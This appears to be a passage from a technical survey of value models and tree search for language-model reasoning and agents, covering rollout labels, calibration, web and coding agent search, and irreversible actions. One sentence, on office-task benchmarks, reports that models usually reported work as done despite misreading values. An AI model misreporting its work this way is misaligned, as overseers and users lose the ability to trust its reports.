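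*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to mathematics problems. It compared a "soft" label, the fraction of completions that succeed, with a "hard" label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. The hard label records only whether success is possible, so it overrates poor nodes, and more completions make this worse. A node with a value of 0.05 gets a hard label of 1 in 19% of cases with four completions, 34% with eight and 96% with 64.

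The experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers labelled 160 steps by hand, and the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four completions per step. With more completions, the hard labels agreed less often, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Human judgements of correctness are a reasonable check here because the steps came from GSM8K, where correctness and value nearly coincide. Models trained on hard labels performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

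A rollout label also depends on the model that completes the solution. A weak model fails to complete solutions from promising nodes, so those nodes get low labels. In the same experiment, larger models produced better labels.

*AgentRM* (2025) applies rollouts to agents and organises them as a search tree, which lets attempts share their early steps and reduces repeated exploration. But agents often cannot repeat an attempt from the same node because, as Oh and colleagues point out, actions such as sending an email or deleting a file are irreversible. Rollouts therefore work best in simulators that a program can reset.

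#### Human step labels

People can instead read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This catches solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which outcome labels and rollouts count as successes. However, it is expensive and measures only correctness. Annotators would approve 4 + 9 = 13 whether or not it helps solve the problem. They could also judge whether each step helps, but Yu and colleagues note that this takes even more work.

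Human labels also cover only the solutions that people read. PRM800K, a public set of such labels, covers solutions written by GPT-4. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its automatic labels trained a better model than PRM800K did for choosing among open models' answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. It attributes this to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models, and to having four times as much data.

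#### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping needs neither people nor extra completions. It uses the value model's own estimate for the next node, s′, as the label for the current one:

label = r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is any reward received along the way, usually zero until the end, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Only the last node gets its label from the real outcome. Over repeated training rounds, that information spreads back to earlier nodes. For example, once the model has learned that 4 and 6 are worth 0.25 to the random policy, it can learn the value of 4, 4 and 10 without playing the game to the end.

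When a node's training label comes from the next node's estimate, any error in that estimate carries over into the label. The problem is worse when the label uses the highest estimate among several next nodes. Suppose five nodes all have a true value of 0.30, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.17. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.50.

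### Fitting a model to the labels

The value model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number. In *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), an early example, it produces one at every token, so that a program can score the text at any point. For a label y, the two common losses are

squared loss: (V(s) − y)²

cross-entropy loss: −y ln V(s) − (1 − y) ln(1 − V(s))

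Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Yu and colleagues proved that with the squared loss, final outcomes alone are enough to teach a model the value of unfinished solutions. Suppose a partial solution appears n times in the data, and k of those attempts succeed. If the model outputs v for it, the total loss is

k(v − 1)² + (n − k)v²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = k / n, the observed success rate. Cross-entropy loss is minimized at the same v, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A prediction of 0.01 for an attempt that succeeds has a cross-entropy loss of 4.6 but a squared loss of only 0.98.

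The proof assumes that the model can fit every node separately and that each node appears often enough. In practice, a long partial solution rarely appears twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. More detailed labels may be worth collecting when there is little data. On the Game of 24, the model trained on labels for both correctness and usefulness learned faster than the model trained on outcomes, though the outcome-trained model eventually caught up.

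Yu and colleagues used their outcome-trained model to guide a version of Llama2-7B that they had trained on the Game of 24. With 20 candidates per step, the search solved 78.7% of the games. When Llama2-7B instead generated 20 complete solutions and a trained scorer chose the best, it solved 65.3%. Increasing both numbers to 100 raised the figures to 98.3% for the search and 95.3% for choosing among complete solutions. The comparison slightly favours the search because the researchers reported its best result from several beam sizes.

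*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same value model to score partial and complete solutions. The researchers sampled 100 solutions per training problem from each of three versions of Llama2-7B and kept 17 distinct ones from each. They then split these solutions into lines and trained the value model to predict the final outcomes, using a squared loss.

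On the Game of 24, using this model to choose the best of 32 complete solutions gave 54.1% accuracy and used about 2,500 tokens. A tree search that used 2,000 to 4,000 tokens reached 84.3%. On GSM8K, choosing the best of 32 solutions gave 53.4%, and a tree search that used fewer tokens reached 56.0%. So scoring partial solutions helped far more in the Game of 24, where an early step often decides the result.

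### Values for long reasoning

Reasoning models write chains of many thousands of tokens, which have no obvious division into steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided having to define steps by cutting chains at random points. They sampled 14 chains for each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, using DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and cut each chain at four places. The 1.5B model then completed the solution once from every cut.

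After filtering, 2.5 million examples remained. The researchers used them to train a 1.5B-parameter value model with cross-entropy loss to predict whether a completion would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. The value estimate is the probability the model assigns to "correct".

During search, the program extended its partial solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It sampled two continuations of each one, kept the better-scoring half of all the continuations and repeated this until the solutions were finished. The final answer came from a vote weighted by the value estimates. The table gives average accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions, with the 1.5B model as the generator and a budget equivalent to 256 complete solutions:

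| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by value estimates | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search, then the weighted vote | 45.7% |

More than half of the improvement over majority voting came from using the value model on finished solutions. Guiding the search added 2.5 points, which is a small difference on 120 problems. But a second experiment supports it, because accuracy was lower across the budgets tested when the program chose blocks at random and kept the same final vote.

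Shorter blocks made the results worse, so scoring more often is not always better. Scoring took far less than 1% of the computation needed to generate the text.

### Values for agents

Xi and colleagues trained value models for three simulated environments: WebShop, where an agent finds and buys a product that fits a description; BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world; and TextCraft, where it makes items from Minecraft recipes. They used bootstrapping but mixed in information from later in each attempt. Without discounting, the target for a step is its current estimate plus all later changes in the estimate, each weighted by a power of 0.95.

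Suppose the model currently gives 0.3 and 0.5 to the first two steps of an attempt, and the third step ends it successfully. The target for the first step is then 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.5, or about 0.94. If the attempt fails, the last change is −0.5 and the target is about 0.04. The real outcome therefore strongly influences every step's target, and the model's estimates smooth out some of the noise.

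The researchers also added a second loss, which penalises errors in the difference between consecutive estimates:

total loss = value loss + β × progress loss

The researchers argue that agents need this because some useful steps seem to lead away from the goal, such as opening a login page before posting a comment. A perfect value estimate would account for such steps, since it measures the chance of eventual success, but real estimates are imperfect. Results fell when the researchers removed the second loss.

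They compared AgentPRM with a model trained to predict the final outcome at each step. Both guided a beam search that kept eight nodes and tried eight actions from each, with a 3B generator:

| Task | No search | Outcome-trained values | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.4 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 29.8 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

(The figures are success rates in percent for WebShop and TextCraft, and average reward on a 100-point scale for BabyAI.)

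The large gain on WebShop is partly due to the size of the search. The outcome-trained model did better with a smaller beam, but its 59.0% was still 17 points below AgentPRM. On BabyAI, the two models were practically equal.

On WebShop, AgentPRM also beat a model trained on rollouts, by 76.0% to 70.5%, and the rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens. With only 100 test tasks, the gap could be due to chance. The rollout method was also hampered by its hard labels, which used 16 completions per step and so give a node with a value of 0.1 a label of 1 about 81% of the time. The experiment shows that bootstrapping can save computation, but not that it beats well-made rollout labels.

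For agents that deal with customers and use tools, Oh and colleagues obtained a score without training a value model. Their method compares two versions of the same language model, one before and one after reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = β × log [π_after(a | s) / π_before(a | s)]

Here β is a constant that reflects how strongly training kept the new version close to the old one. Reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to reward more likely, so the change in an action's probability indicates how good the action is. The researchers proved that the ratio exactly equals the advantage if training has found the best possible policy for its objective, even when tools and users respond unpredictably. It is hard to know how close a released model is to that policy.

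When the method chose among eight attempts per task, average success was 38.8% with Gemma4-4B and 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. The best of three general-purpose trained reward models reached 33.6% and 54.9%, about the same as choosing at random. An oracle choosing among the same attempts would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%.

The researchers chose a rule for combining the token scores separately for each task, which favours their method, but a single rule for all tasks also beat the alternatives. The method needs the token probabilities of both versions, so outsiders can use it only with models whose developers release both.

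Search methods for programming often rely on tests instead. According to Wei and colleagues, these methods typically treat a complete block or function as a node and score it by running it. This scoring is reliable for finished code but gives no value for a half-written program or an unfinished plan.

### Values learned under another policy

A value model learns how often a particular policy succeeds, so its estimates can be misleading for another policy. Suppose one node requires a short but difficult argument, and another requires a long routine calculation. A weak model might succeed 10% of the time from the first node and 40% from the second, while a strong model might succeed 90% and 70% of the time. A search guided by a value model trained on the weak model's attempts would then choose the second node, even though the strong model is more likely to succeed from the first.

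Wang and colleagues trained their value model on completions by a 1.5B generator. With that generator and a 7B one, value-guided search beat majority voting by about 6 percentage points. With a 14B generator, the lead shrank to 1.4 points, and on one of the four competitions the search scored 59.6% while majority voting scored 67.0%. The larger generators had smaller budgets, so the results are not directly comparable, but the researchers also suspect that the 14B model's chains were too unlike the training data. They recommend training a new value model on attempts by generators of similar ability.

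Further training of the generator can cause the same problem. *Math-Shepherd* used its step scorer to choose among 256 solutions from a 7B generator, which gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, using rewards from the same scorer, the scorer's choices reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. One reason may be that the generator had already learned to avoid the mistakes the scorer could detect.

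Rankings sometimes transfer better between models. When Oh and colleagues used the two versions of Gemma4-4B to score attempts by two Qwen models on airline customer-service tasks, the scores separated successes from failures about as well as the Qwen models' own scores did.

Even with the right generator, a value trained on single attempts underestimates what a search can achieve from the same node, because search changes the policy. A value of 0.375 usually means that a single continuation has a 37.5% chance of success. If the program can make five independent attempts from that node and recognise a success, its chance is 1 − 0.625⁵, or about 90%.

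### Calibration

An evaluator is calibrated if its scores match the observed success rates. For example, about 70% of the nodes it scores near 0.7 should lead to success. To check this, a developer groups new nodes by score, completes each one with the intended policy and compares each group's average score with the share that succeeded. With 100 nodes in a group, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, so a reliable check needs many nodes.

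Value estimates can rank nodes correctly without being calibrated. If every calibrated score is halved, the order of the nodes stays the same, but a node with a 70% chance of success now has a score of 0.35. A beam search would make the same choices, whereas a search that stops at a score of 0.6 would continue past that node.

Most experiments on value models only test ranking. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the airline tasks, Oh and colleagues' scores had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 across four models. The scores therefore help predict success, but AUROC does not show which score corresponds to a 70% chance of success.

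Both losses favour calibrated estimates in principle, because each is minimised when the estimate equals the true success rate. But the model can only match the success rate in its training data, which may differ from the rate in use. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed problems on which all 56 completions failed. This removed faulty problems but also those too hard for the generator, so the estimates are likely to be too high on very hard problems. Hard rollout labels have a similar effect.

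Adding scores together can also produce a number that is no longer a probability. One method in the survey by Wei and colleagues, for example, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a step score and a score for the final outcome. Such a sum may still rank nodes well.

A developer can often correct the scale without retraining the model by recording how often nodes with each score succeed and replacing the score with that rate. This works even for the improvised scores in the Game of 24. If 80% of nodes with a score of 60 lead to a solution, 0.8 replaces 60 for that generator and that kind of game. The correction does not improve the ranking, and the developer has to repeat it when the policy or the mix of problems changes. The recorded nodes must also resemble those the search will select, since search tends to select nodes that the evaluator overrates.

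### What training adds to a prompted score

The simplest alternative to a value model is to ask a language model for a score. This requires no training data and works on a new task immediately. Averaging several scores, as some web agents do, reduces random variation but does not remove consistent bias.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, measured what training adds by comparing the same evaluator before and after. Their method, self-taught lookahead, uses no human labels or real rewards. It starts with a prompted model and lets an agent explore. At each node, the program tries several actions, has the model score the results and uses the highest score as the new target:

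label = γ × max V(s′)

The model also learns to write an explanation before its score. The explanation names the best next action, describes the page that action leads to and gives the reason for that page's score. After training, the model predicts the next page, so it can look one step ahead without visiting it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,500 examples from 50 WebShop tasks. They then tested it on 500 new tasks, with GPT-3.5 proposing the actions and three attempts per task:

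| Evaluator | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after self-taught lookahead | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.6% |

Training therefore made a small model about as good an evaluator as GPT-3.5, though still somewhat worse than GPT-4o. Searching with the trained model was also about ten times cheaper than searching with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The explanations in the training data seem to have mattered more than the scores. In a separate comparison, training on scores alone raised success from 30% to 34%, while training on both scores and full explanations raised it to 42%.

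Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the proposer made no significant difference, whereas in the Game of 24 the proposer mattered most. The researchers attribute this to the proposed actions being varied enough that the evaluator's choice among them decided the outcome.

The method never uses real outcomes, so its scores are not tied to actual success rates, and taking the maximum tends to inflate them. The method depends on the model judging final results more accurately than early steps. In a test on the Game of 24, the more accurate judgments of final results took several rounds of training to reach the earlier nodes. After four rounds, the trained model was at least as good an evaluator as GPT-4o, but on harder games not seen in training, its performance fell before it improved.

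Stronger models are also better evaluators, even without being trained as evaluators. Oh and colleagues compared their own scores with those of a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6. On retail customer-service tasks, Sonnet's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for attempts by three of the four agents, while theirs was between 0.67 and 0.72. On the airline tasks, of which there were only 50, their scores were clearly better for three of the four agents and about equal for the other. A developer with a strong model should therefore test it as a prompted evaluator before training a new one. Training makes more sense when the search has to score thousands of nodes cheaply, or when there are enough real outcomes to fit the scores to the policy that will use them.

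## Tree search by agents that act in an environment

In the Game of 24, a program can return to any earlier node by putting the old numbers back in the prompt. An agent's branches are actions that affect things outside the prompt, such as clicking a button, editing a file or calling a tool. The agent usually has to carry out an action to learn its result, so each new node requires a step in the environment as well as model calls. To try a different branch, the program has to return the website or file system to its earlier state. Some actions, such as placing an order, cannot be undone.

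Each node in the search tree includes the state of the environment as well as the text so far. The agent often sees only part of that state. An agent on a shopping site, for example, sees the page but not the shop's database. Copying old text back into the prompt to return to an earlier node doesn't undo changes to the database.

### Best-first search on the web

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) gave web agents a best-first search and tested it on WebArena and VisualWebArena. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that involve images. A typical request is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000.

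The frontier is a priority queue, a list from which the program always takes the entry with the highest score. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program takes the top node from the queue and brings the website to that state.
2. The evaluator scores the node. If this is the highest score so far, the program records the node as the best state.
3. The search stops if the score reaches the acceptance threshold or if the program has now scored 20 nodes.
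4. Otherwise, the model proposes five next actions, unless the node is already at the depth limit of 5. The resulting nodes enter the queue with their parent's score.

The program samples 20 replies from the model and keeps the five most common actions. When the search stops, the program goes to the best state it found. If the task is not finished, it starts a new search from there. The agent can take at most five actions in total.

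The children enter the queue at their parent's score because scoring them properly would mean visiting all five pages and returning to the parent each time. Suppose a shop's homepage scores 0.5, so its five children enter at 0.5. The program visits one of them and scores it 0.3, so that page's own children enter at 0.3, behind the homepage's four remaining children. If the next of those four scores 0.7, its children go to the top of the queue, although any of them may be a dead end.

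The evaluator is a model that can read images. It receives the task, recent screenshots, the earlier actions and the page's URL, and judges whether the agent has succeeded. Each judgement scores 1 for success, 0.5 if the agent has not succeeded but seems to be on the way, and 0 otherwise. The program samples 20 judgements and averages their scores.

These averages are not calibrated probabilities. Eight judgements of "success", eight of "on the way" and four of "failure" give (8 + 4) / 20 = 0.6. Twelve of "success" and eight of "failure" also give 0.6, though these judgements contradict each other about whether the task is finished. The search can still work with such scores. On one WebArena task, no page reached 1.0, so the search used its whole budget and the agent chose a state with a score of 0.68, which was a success.

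### Results and ablations

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Without search, GPT-4o solved only 19.8% of the VisualWebArena tasks even when it was allowed more actions, up to 30.

The weaker Llama-3-70B improved more, from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena, with GPT-4o scoring its nodes. When an open 34-billion-parameter model scored the nodes instead, Llama-3-70B reached 13.5%, so about a third of the gain came from the stronger evaluator.

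The benefit was largest on tasks of medium length, which take a person four to nine actions. GPT-4o's success rate on these rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks that take ten or more actions, it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, and many of those tasks could not be completed within the limit of five actions.

Koh and colleagues then varied the parts of the search on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The full search in this table has a depth of 5, a branching factor of 5, a budget of 20 and 20 judgements per node:

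| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Full search | 37.0% |
| Budget of 5 | 32.0% |
| Depth of 3 | 35.5% |
| Depth of 2 | 35.0% |
| Depth of 1 | 32.0% |
| Depth of 1, branching factor of 3 | 26.0% |
| Five judgements per node | 32.5% |
| One judgement per node | 28.5% |
| Open 34B model as evaluator | 30.0% |
| True reward as evaluator | 43.5% |

Each task counts for half a percentage point, so the results at depths of 2 and 5 differ by only four tasks. The number of judgements per node had a larger effect. Compared with no search, search solved eight more tasks with one judgement per node and 25 more with 20.

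The true reward is the benchmark's check of whether the task is complete. It recognises every success but gives no credit for partial progress. Even with this check, the search failed on more than half the tasks because it never reached a successful state within its limits, so better judgement alone would not have been enough.

Best-of-N is a fairer baseline than a single attempt. The researchers had GPT-4o make several complete attempts and used the same evaluator to choose among them. The success rate levelled off at about 30% with seven attempts. Five attempts used roughly as much computation as a search with a budget of 5, which solved 32.0% of tasks, so at that budget the tree's advantage may be only a few tasks. The advantage was larger at higher budgets because tree search kept improving.

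### Web agents without a search tree

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and improvements in models since 2024 have raised success rates more than tree search did. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Web Navigation on VWA-910*, a leaderboard for the full VisualWebArena, listed a success rate of 38.4% for GPT-5.2, which worked from screenshots with labelled elements, as GPT-4o had. The best agent listed reached 58.3%.

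Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks* shows a similar change. In January 2026, a tree-search agent built on GPT-4o stood at 54.6%. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code, which use an ordinary agent loop, scored 58.1% and 68%.

The clearest figures for agents without search come from desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) marks entries that combined several attempts. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without combining attempts, with a limit of 100 steps. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

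These results do not show whether tree search would help the newer models, because the leaderboards do not compare the same model with and without it. The office tasks leave little room for improvement. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading values on the screen, and the models usually reported the work as done anyway. An evaluator that reads the same screenshots could easily make the same mistakes.

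Longer tasks leave more room for improvement but make search slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. If each new branch meant repeating half of such a task, 20 branches would take nearly seven hours.

### Language Agent Tree Search

In the best-first search above, a node keeps the score it received when the program visited it, whatever happens further down the branch. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, revises its values as results come in. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to agents.

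Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree. At every level, the program selects the child s with the highest upper confidence bound:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the node's current average value, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is a bonus for nodes that the search has rarely tried, and the constant w sets its size. Here is one choice between two nodes, with ten visits to the parent and w = 1:

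| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Visits | 8 | 2 |
| Bonus | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Total | 1.14 | 1.57 |

The program selects B, even though its average is lower, because two visits are weak evidence. If the next two visits to B both return 0, its average falls to 0.25 and its total to 1.04. A's total is then 1.16, so the program goes back to A. With w = 0.1, it would have chosen A from the start.

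When the program reaches a node with no children, the rest of the round proceeds as follows:

1. **Expansion.** The model samples several actions, usually five. The program carries out each one and stores the result in a new node.
2. **Evaluation.** The model scores each new node after seeing the result. The program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
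3. **Simulation.** The search continues from the most promising new node, expanding and scoring as it goes, until the attempt ends.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program passes the final reward r back to every node on the path and updates its average: new V = (old V × (N − 1) + r) / N, where N includes the current visit.

If the attempt fails, the model also writes a short account of what went wrong, which it can read in later rounds. The search ends when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

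With GPT-3.5, the method correctly answered 63% of 100 questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. A single ReAct attempt correctly answered 32%. Taking the best of 50 attempts raised this to 38%, and the best of 250 raised it to 42%. The test environment gave every method feedback on whether its answer was correct. Real users' questions don't come with this feedback, so these figures measure how well the search works when reliable feedback is available.

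Even with that feedback, accuracy fell to 37% without the model's own scores. Replacing the selection rule and the value updates with depth-first search gave 42%, and removing the written accounts of failure gave 58%.

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the method bought a fully correct product in 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 32% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts, a difference of three tasks. The stronger evidence of improvement is the average share of requirements that the product met, which rose from 59.1% to 75.9%.

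The method also worked on short programming problems, where the feedback was more realistic. The model wrote its own tests, and the reward was the share of them that a program passed. GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the problems with tree search and 56.9% with ReAct. With GPT-4, tree search reached 92.7%, but Reflexion, which retries along a single path and writes notes on its failures, had already reached 91.0%.

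### Scoring a tool call before and after

Language Agent Tree Search carries out every action it expands, even obviously unsuitable ones. *ToolTree* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a score before each tool call. A language model estimates from 0 to 1 how useful the call would be, based on the task so far, a description of the tool and a draft of the inputs. The program drops calls that score below a pruning threshold and keeps only the best few of the rest.

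The early score, r_pre, also changes the selection formula:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ × r_pre(s, a) × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of taking action a from node s, and λ has the same role as w above. In the earlier example, suppose the calls leading to A and B had early scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their totals would be 1.08 and 0.82 instead of 1.14 and 1.57, so the program would choose A. A low early score keeps the search from visiting an action merely because it is untried.

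After the call, the model scores the actual output. The program uses this second score to update Q along the path, and stops extending that branch if the score is too low. The program also stores outputs, so an identical call within the same round doesn't have to run again.

One task showed a photograph of a road sign and asked for the distance from London to Paris in miles. In its first round, the agent read the text on the sign and answered "343 km", which scored 0.2. By the fifth round, it was zooming in before reading, and its answer scored 0.5 although it was still in kilometres. In the tenth round, the agent added a unit conversion, and its answer of 213.75 miles scored 0.9. The correct conversion is 213.13 miles (343 × 0.621371), so the judge gave a high score to an answer with a small arithmetic error.

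On GTA, a benchmark with 14 tools, ToolTree with GPT-4o averaged 66.95 on a scale that combines tool choice, inputs, planning and execution. With the same budget, Language Agent Tree Search averaged 64.78 and ReAct 58.46. Most of the improvement over ReAct therefore came from tree search in general, and about two points from the changes specific to ToolTree.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method without each score and without both. The full method had an accuracy of 76.4% and used 18,200 tokens. Accuracy fell to 71.8% without the early score, 68.9% without the later score, and 66.7% without either, when the method used 24,300 tokens. The real output is more informative than a prediction, but the prediction is useful because it is available before the program makes the call.

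### Returning to an earlier state

Koh and colleagues returned to a node by resetting the website and repeating every action on the path to it, so reaching a node at depth k takes k actions. If a search visits 20 nodes at an average depth of 3, the agent performs 60 actions, of which 20 are new, and the program resets the site up to 20 times. The browser's back button would have been faster, but it can lose the scroll position or text the agent has typed.

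Replay is also unreliable when a site changes between visits, since a button may have moved or a product may have sold out. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reduces both problems. It saves the address of any page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from its parent page. To return to a node, it jumps to the nearest saved page and repeats only the remaining actions. It does this in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab where it was.

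Coding agents can return to an earlier state more easily, because most of their work is in files. *SWE-Replay* (2026) stores the changes to the project's files after each step and reapplies them to restore a node. It repeats the original actions only if the agent changed something other than these files, for example by installing a package.

A full snapshot saves the entire machine, including databases and running programs. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested whether going back to such snapshots is better than starting again. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they used. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on five command-line tasks, five times each, with a million tokens per run. The model solved 17 of the 25 runs when it had up to three fresh attempts, and six when it had one attempt followed by up to two continuations from that attempt's snapshots.

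Restoring the snapshots worked, but continuing from them had other disadvantages. Each continuation shared a budget with the first attempt, and the snapshot preserved that attempt's mistakes as well as its progress. The new agent had the old agent's files but not its understanding of them. One continuation used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt at the same task used about 90,000. The program ranked snapshots by simple signs of activity, such as file edits, which are poor value estimates.

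Snapshots did help on a task that the researchers designed around a database outside the project's files. Agents that started from a snapshot solved it in four of five runs, while those that started from scratch or with only the saved file changes never solved it. A developer should therefore save the whole machine when important progress is outside the files, and otherwise save only the files.

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problems of choosing a state and handing over the work. A node in its tree is a finished stretch of work, saved with a short summary, its context and a snapshot of the project. The model reads the summaries of all the nodes, picks a node and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program then restores that node, and the same model carries out the instruction with the details of that path in its context. The method uses no value estimates,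 because the model chooses the next node directly.

TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. FoldAgent, which can delegate subtasks to temporary branches but cannot resume an abandoned branch, solved 43.3%. Both systems used the same 9-billion-parameter model, further trained for each system.

TreeFlex also took longer, at 29.3 minutes per attempt against FoldAgent's 6.4. Three attempts by FoldAgent would take about 19 minutes, and at least one of the three was correct on 57.8% of the problems. A developer would still need a way to recognise a correct attempt, since the agent can't see the benchmark's tests.

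It is also unclear how much of the gain came from backtracking. Training raised TreeFlex's success rate from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the share of attempts that returned to an earlier node fell from 43.0% to 12.2%. Before training, FoldAgent with a better prompt had a success rate of 49.5%, close to TreeFlex's 51.1%. Keeping irrelevant history out of the context and finishing reliably may have mattered more than the tree.

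Running code can also provide a score for choosing between branches. The search in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) takes a test that reproduces the reported bug, runs it with and without the proposed fix, and uses the results to prune branches or stop. It solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 46.8% for eight samples, and took about half as many steps as the eight samples did.

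### Actions that cannot be undone

Zhou and colleagues state that their method assumes the agent can return to earlier states. That assumption holds when the agent looks up articles or runs a program in isolation, but not when it sends an email. The problem is worse with best-of-N, because an agent that makes five complete attempts to buy a pair of shoes may place five orders before the evaluator compares them.

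One remedy is to block such actions during the search. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise them, or writing rules that put certain pages off limits. Blocking makes exploration safer, but an agent that can never take an irreversible step cannot finish many tasks, such as ordering a product.

WebOperator postpones these actions instead. Before clicking, it checks the element's type and label. It treats most buttons as risky, but not links or buttons labelled "search" or "back". The search then tries safe actions first and keeps only the highest-scored risky action in its frontier.

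After each action, the program checks the requests the browser sent to the server. Requests that submit or delete data usually change the site, while those that only fetch data usually don't. If the action changed the site, the program discards all earlier nodes and makes the current page the new root, because the earlier nodes describe the site as it was before the change.

The first check is cautious, since only about 37% of the actions it flagged in advance changed anything. The second check keeps the tree accurate but comes too late to prevent harm. Using a separate browser tab doesn't protect the server either, because an order placed in that tab is still a real order.

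These details mattered in an experiment on 155 WebArena tasks. An agent that chose among several proposed actions without backtracking solved 54.8%, and adding a simple tree search lowered this to 51.6%. Saving pages and handling risky actions did not change the result, but a better rule for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7%, and checking each backtrack in a separate tab raised it to 60.0%. Compared with the agent without a tree, the complete system solved eight more tasks and the simple tree solved five fewer. These differences are uncertain with so few tasks, but they give no reason to expect backtracking to help by default.

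A sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, lets the agent try risky actions without real consequences. The program searches in the copy and then carries out only the chosen path in the real environment. This suits software projects, which are easy to copy, but is harder for a public website, whose database the developer cannot copy. The sandbox must also block outside connections, because restoring a snapshot does not undo a sent email.

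When no copy of the environment is available, a world model can predict what an action would do. *SPIRAL*, by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, uses one language model to propose a tool call, write a plausible result for it, and rate whether the step makes sense. A Monte Carlo tree search passes the ratings back up the tree, and no real tool runs during planning.

They compared this with a majority vote over chains of thought on everyday planning tasks. With Llama 4 Maverick, success on multi-step tasks rose from about 50% to 80%. With Llama 3.3 70B, success on all tasks rose from about 95% to 98%. The search made more model calls than a vote over three or five chains but used fewer tokens in total.

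A simulated result may be plausible but wrong, because the language model lacks facts such as whether a particular flight has seats left. These errors compound over a long plan, as they do in a chain of thought. The agent should compare each real result with the prediction as it carries out the plan, and search again from the current state when they differ.

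## Choosing an output from scored nodes

When a search ends, the program must choose one answer from many scored nodes. Most programs use the same scores that guided the search, although guiding a search and choosing an answer can require scores of different quality.

### Steering and picking

A score can steer a beam search that keeps five nodes as long as it places a good node among the top five. In the Game of 24 example, the two dead ends in the beam did no harm. Steering fails badly only when the program prunes every correct path. Choosing an output is stricter because the program returns only the top node, so the score must rank a good node first.

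Software tests have the opposite weakness, since they can pick the best finished program but can't score a half-written one.

### Selection rules on one small tree

Suppose a search on a mathematics problem has produced eight leaves, which are nodes with a final answer. Each leaf appears below with its answer and its score:

```
root
├── A
│   ├── 18  (0.90)
│   ├── 12  (0.30)
│   └── 12  (0.25)
├── B
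│   ├── 15  (0.70)
│   └── one more step
│       └── 30  (0.60)
└── C
    ├── 21  (0.55)
    ├── 21  (0.50)
    └── 12  (0.20)
```

| Rule | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored leaf | The top score is 0.90 | 18 |
| Value passed back by maximum | A 0.90, B 0.70, C 0.55, then the best leaf under A | 18 |
| Value passed back by mean | A 0.48, B 0.65, C 0.42, then the best leaf under B | 15 |
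| Majority vote over leaves | 12 has three leaves, 21 has two | 12 |
| Vote weighted by value | 21 has 1.05, 18 has 0.90, 12 has 0.75 | 21 |
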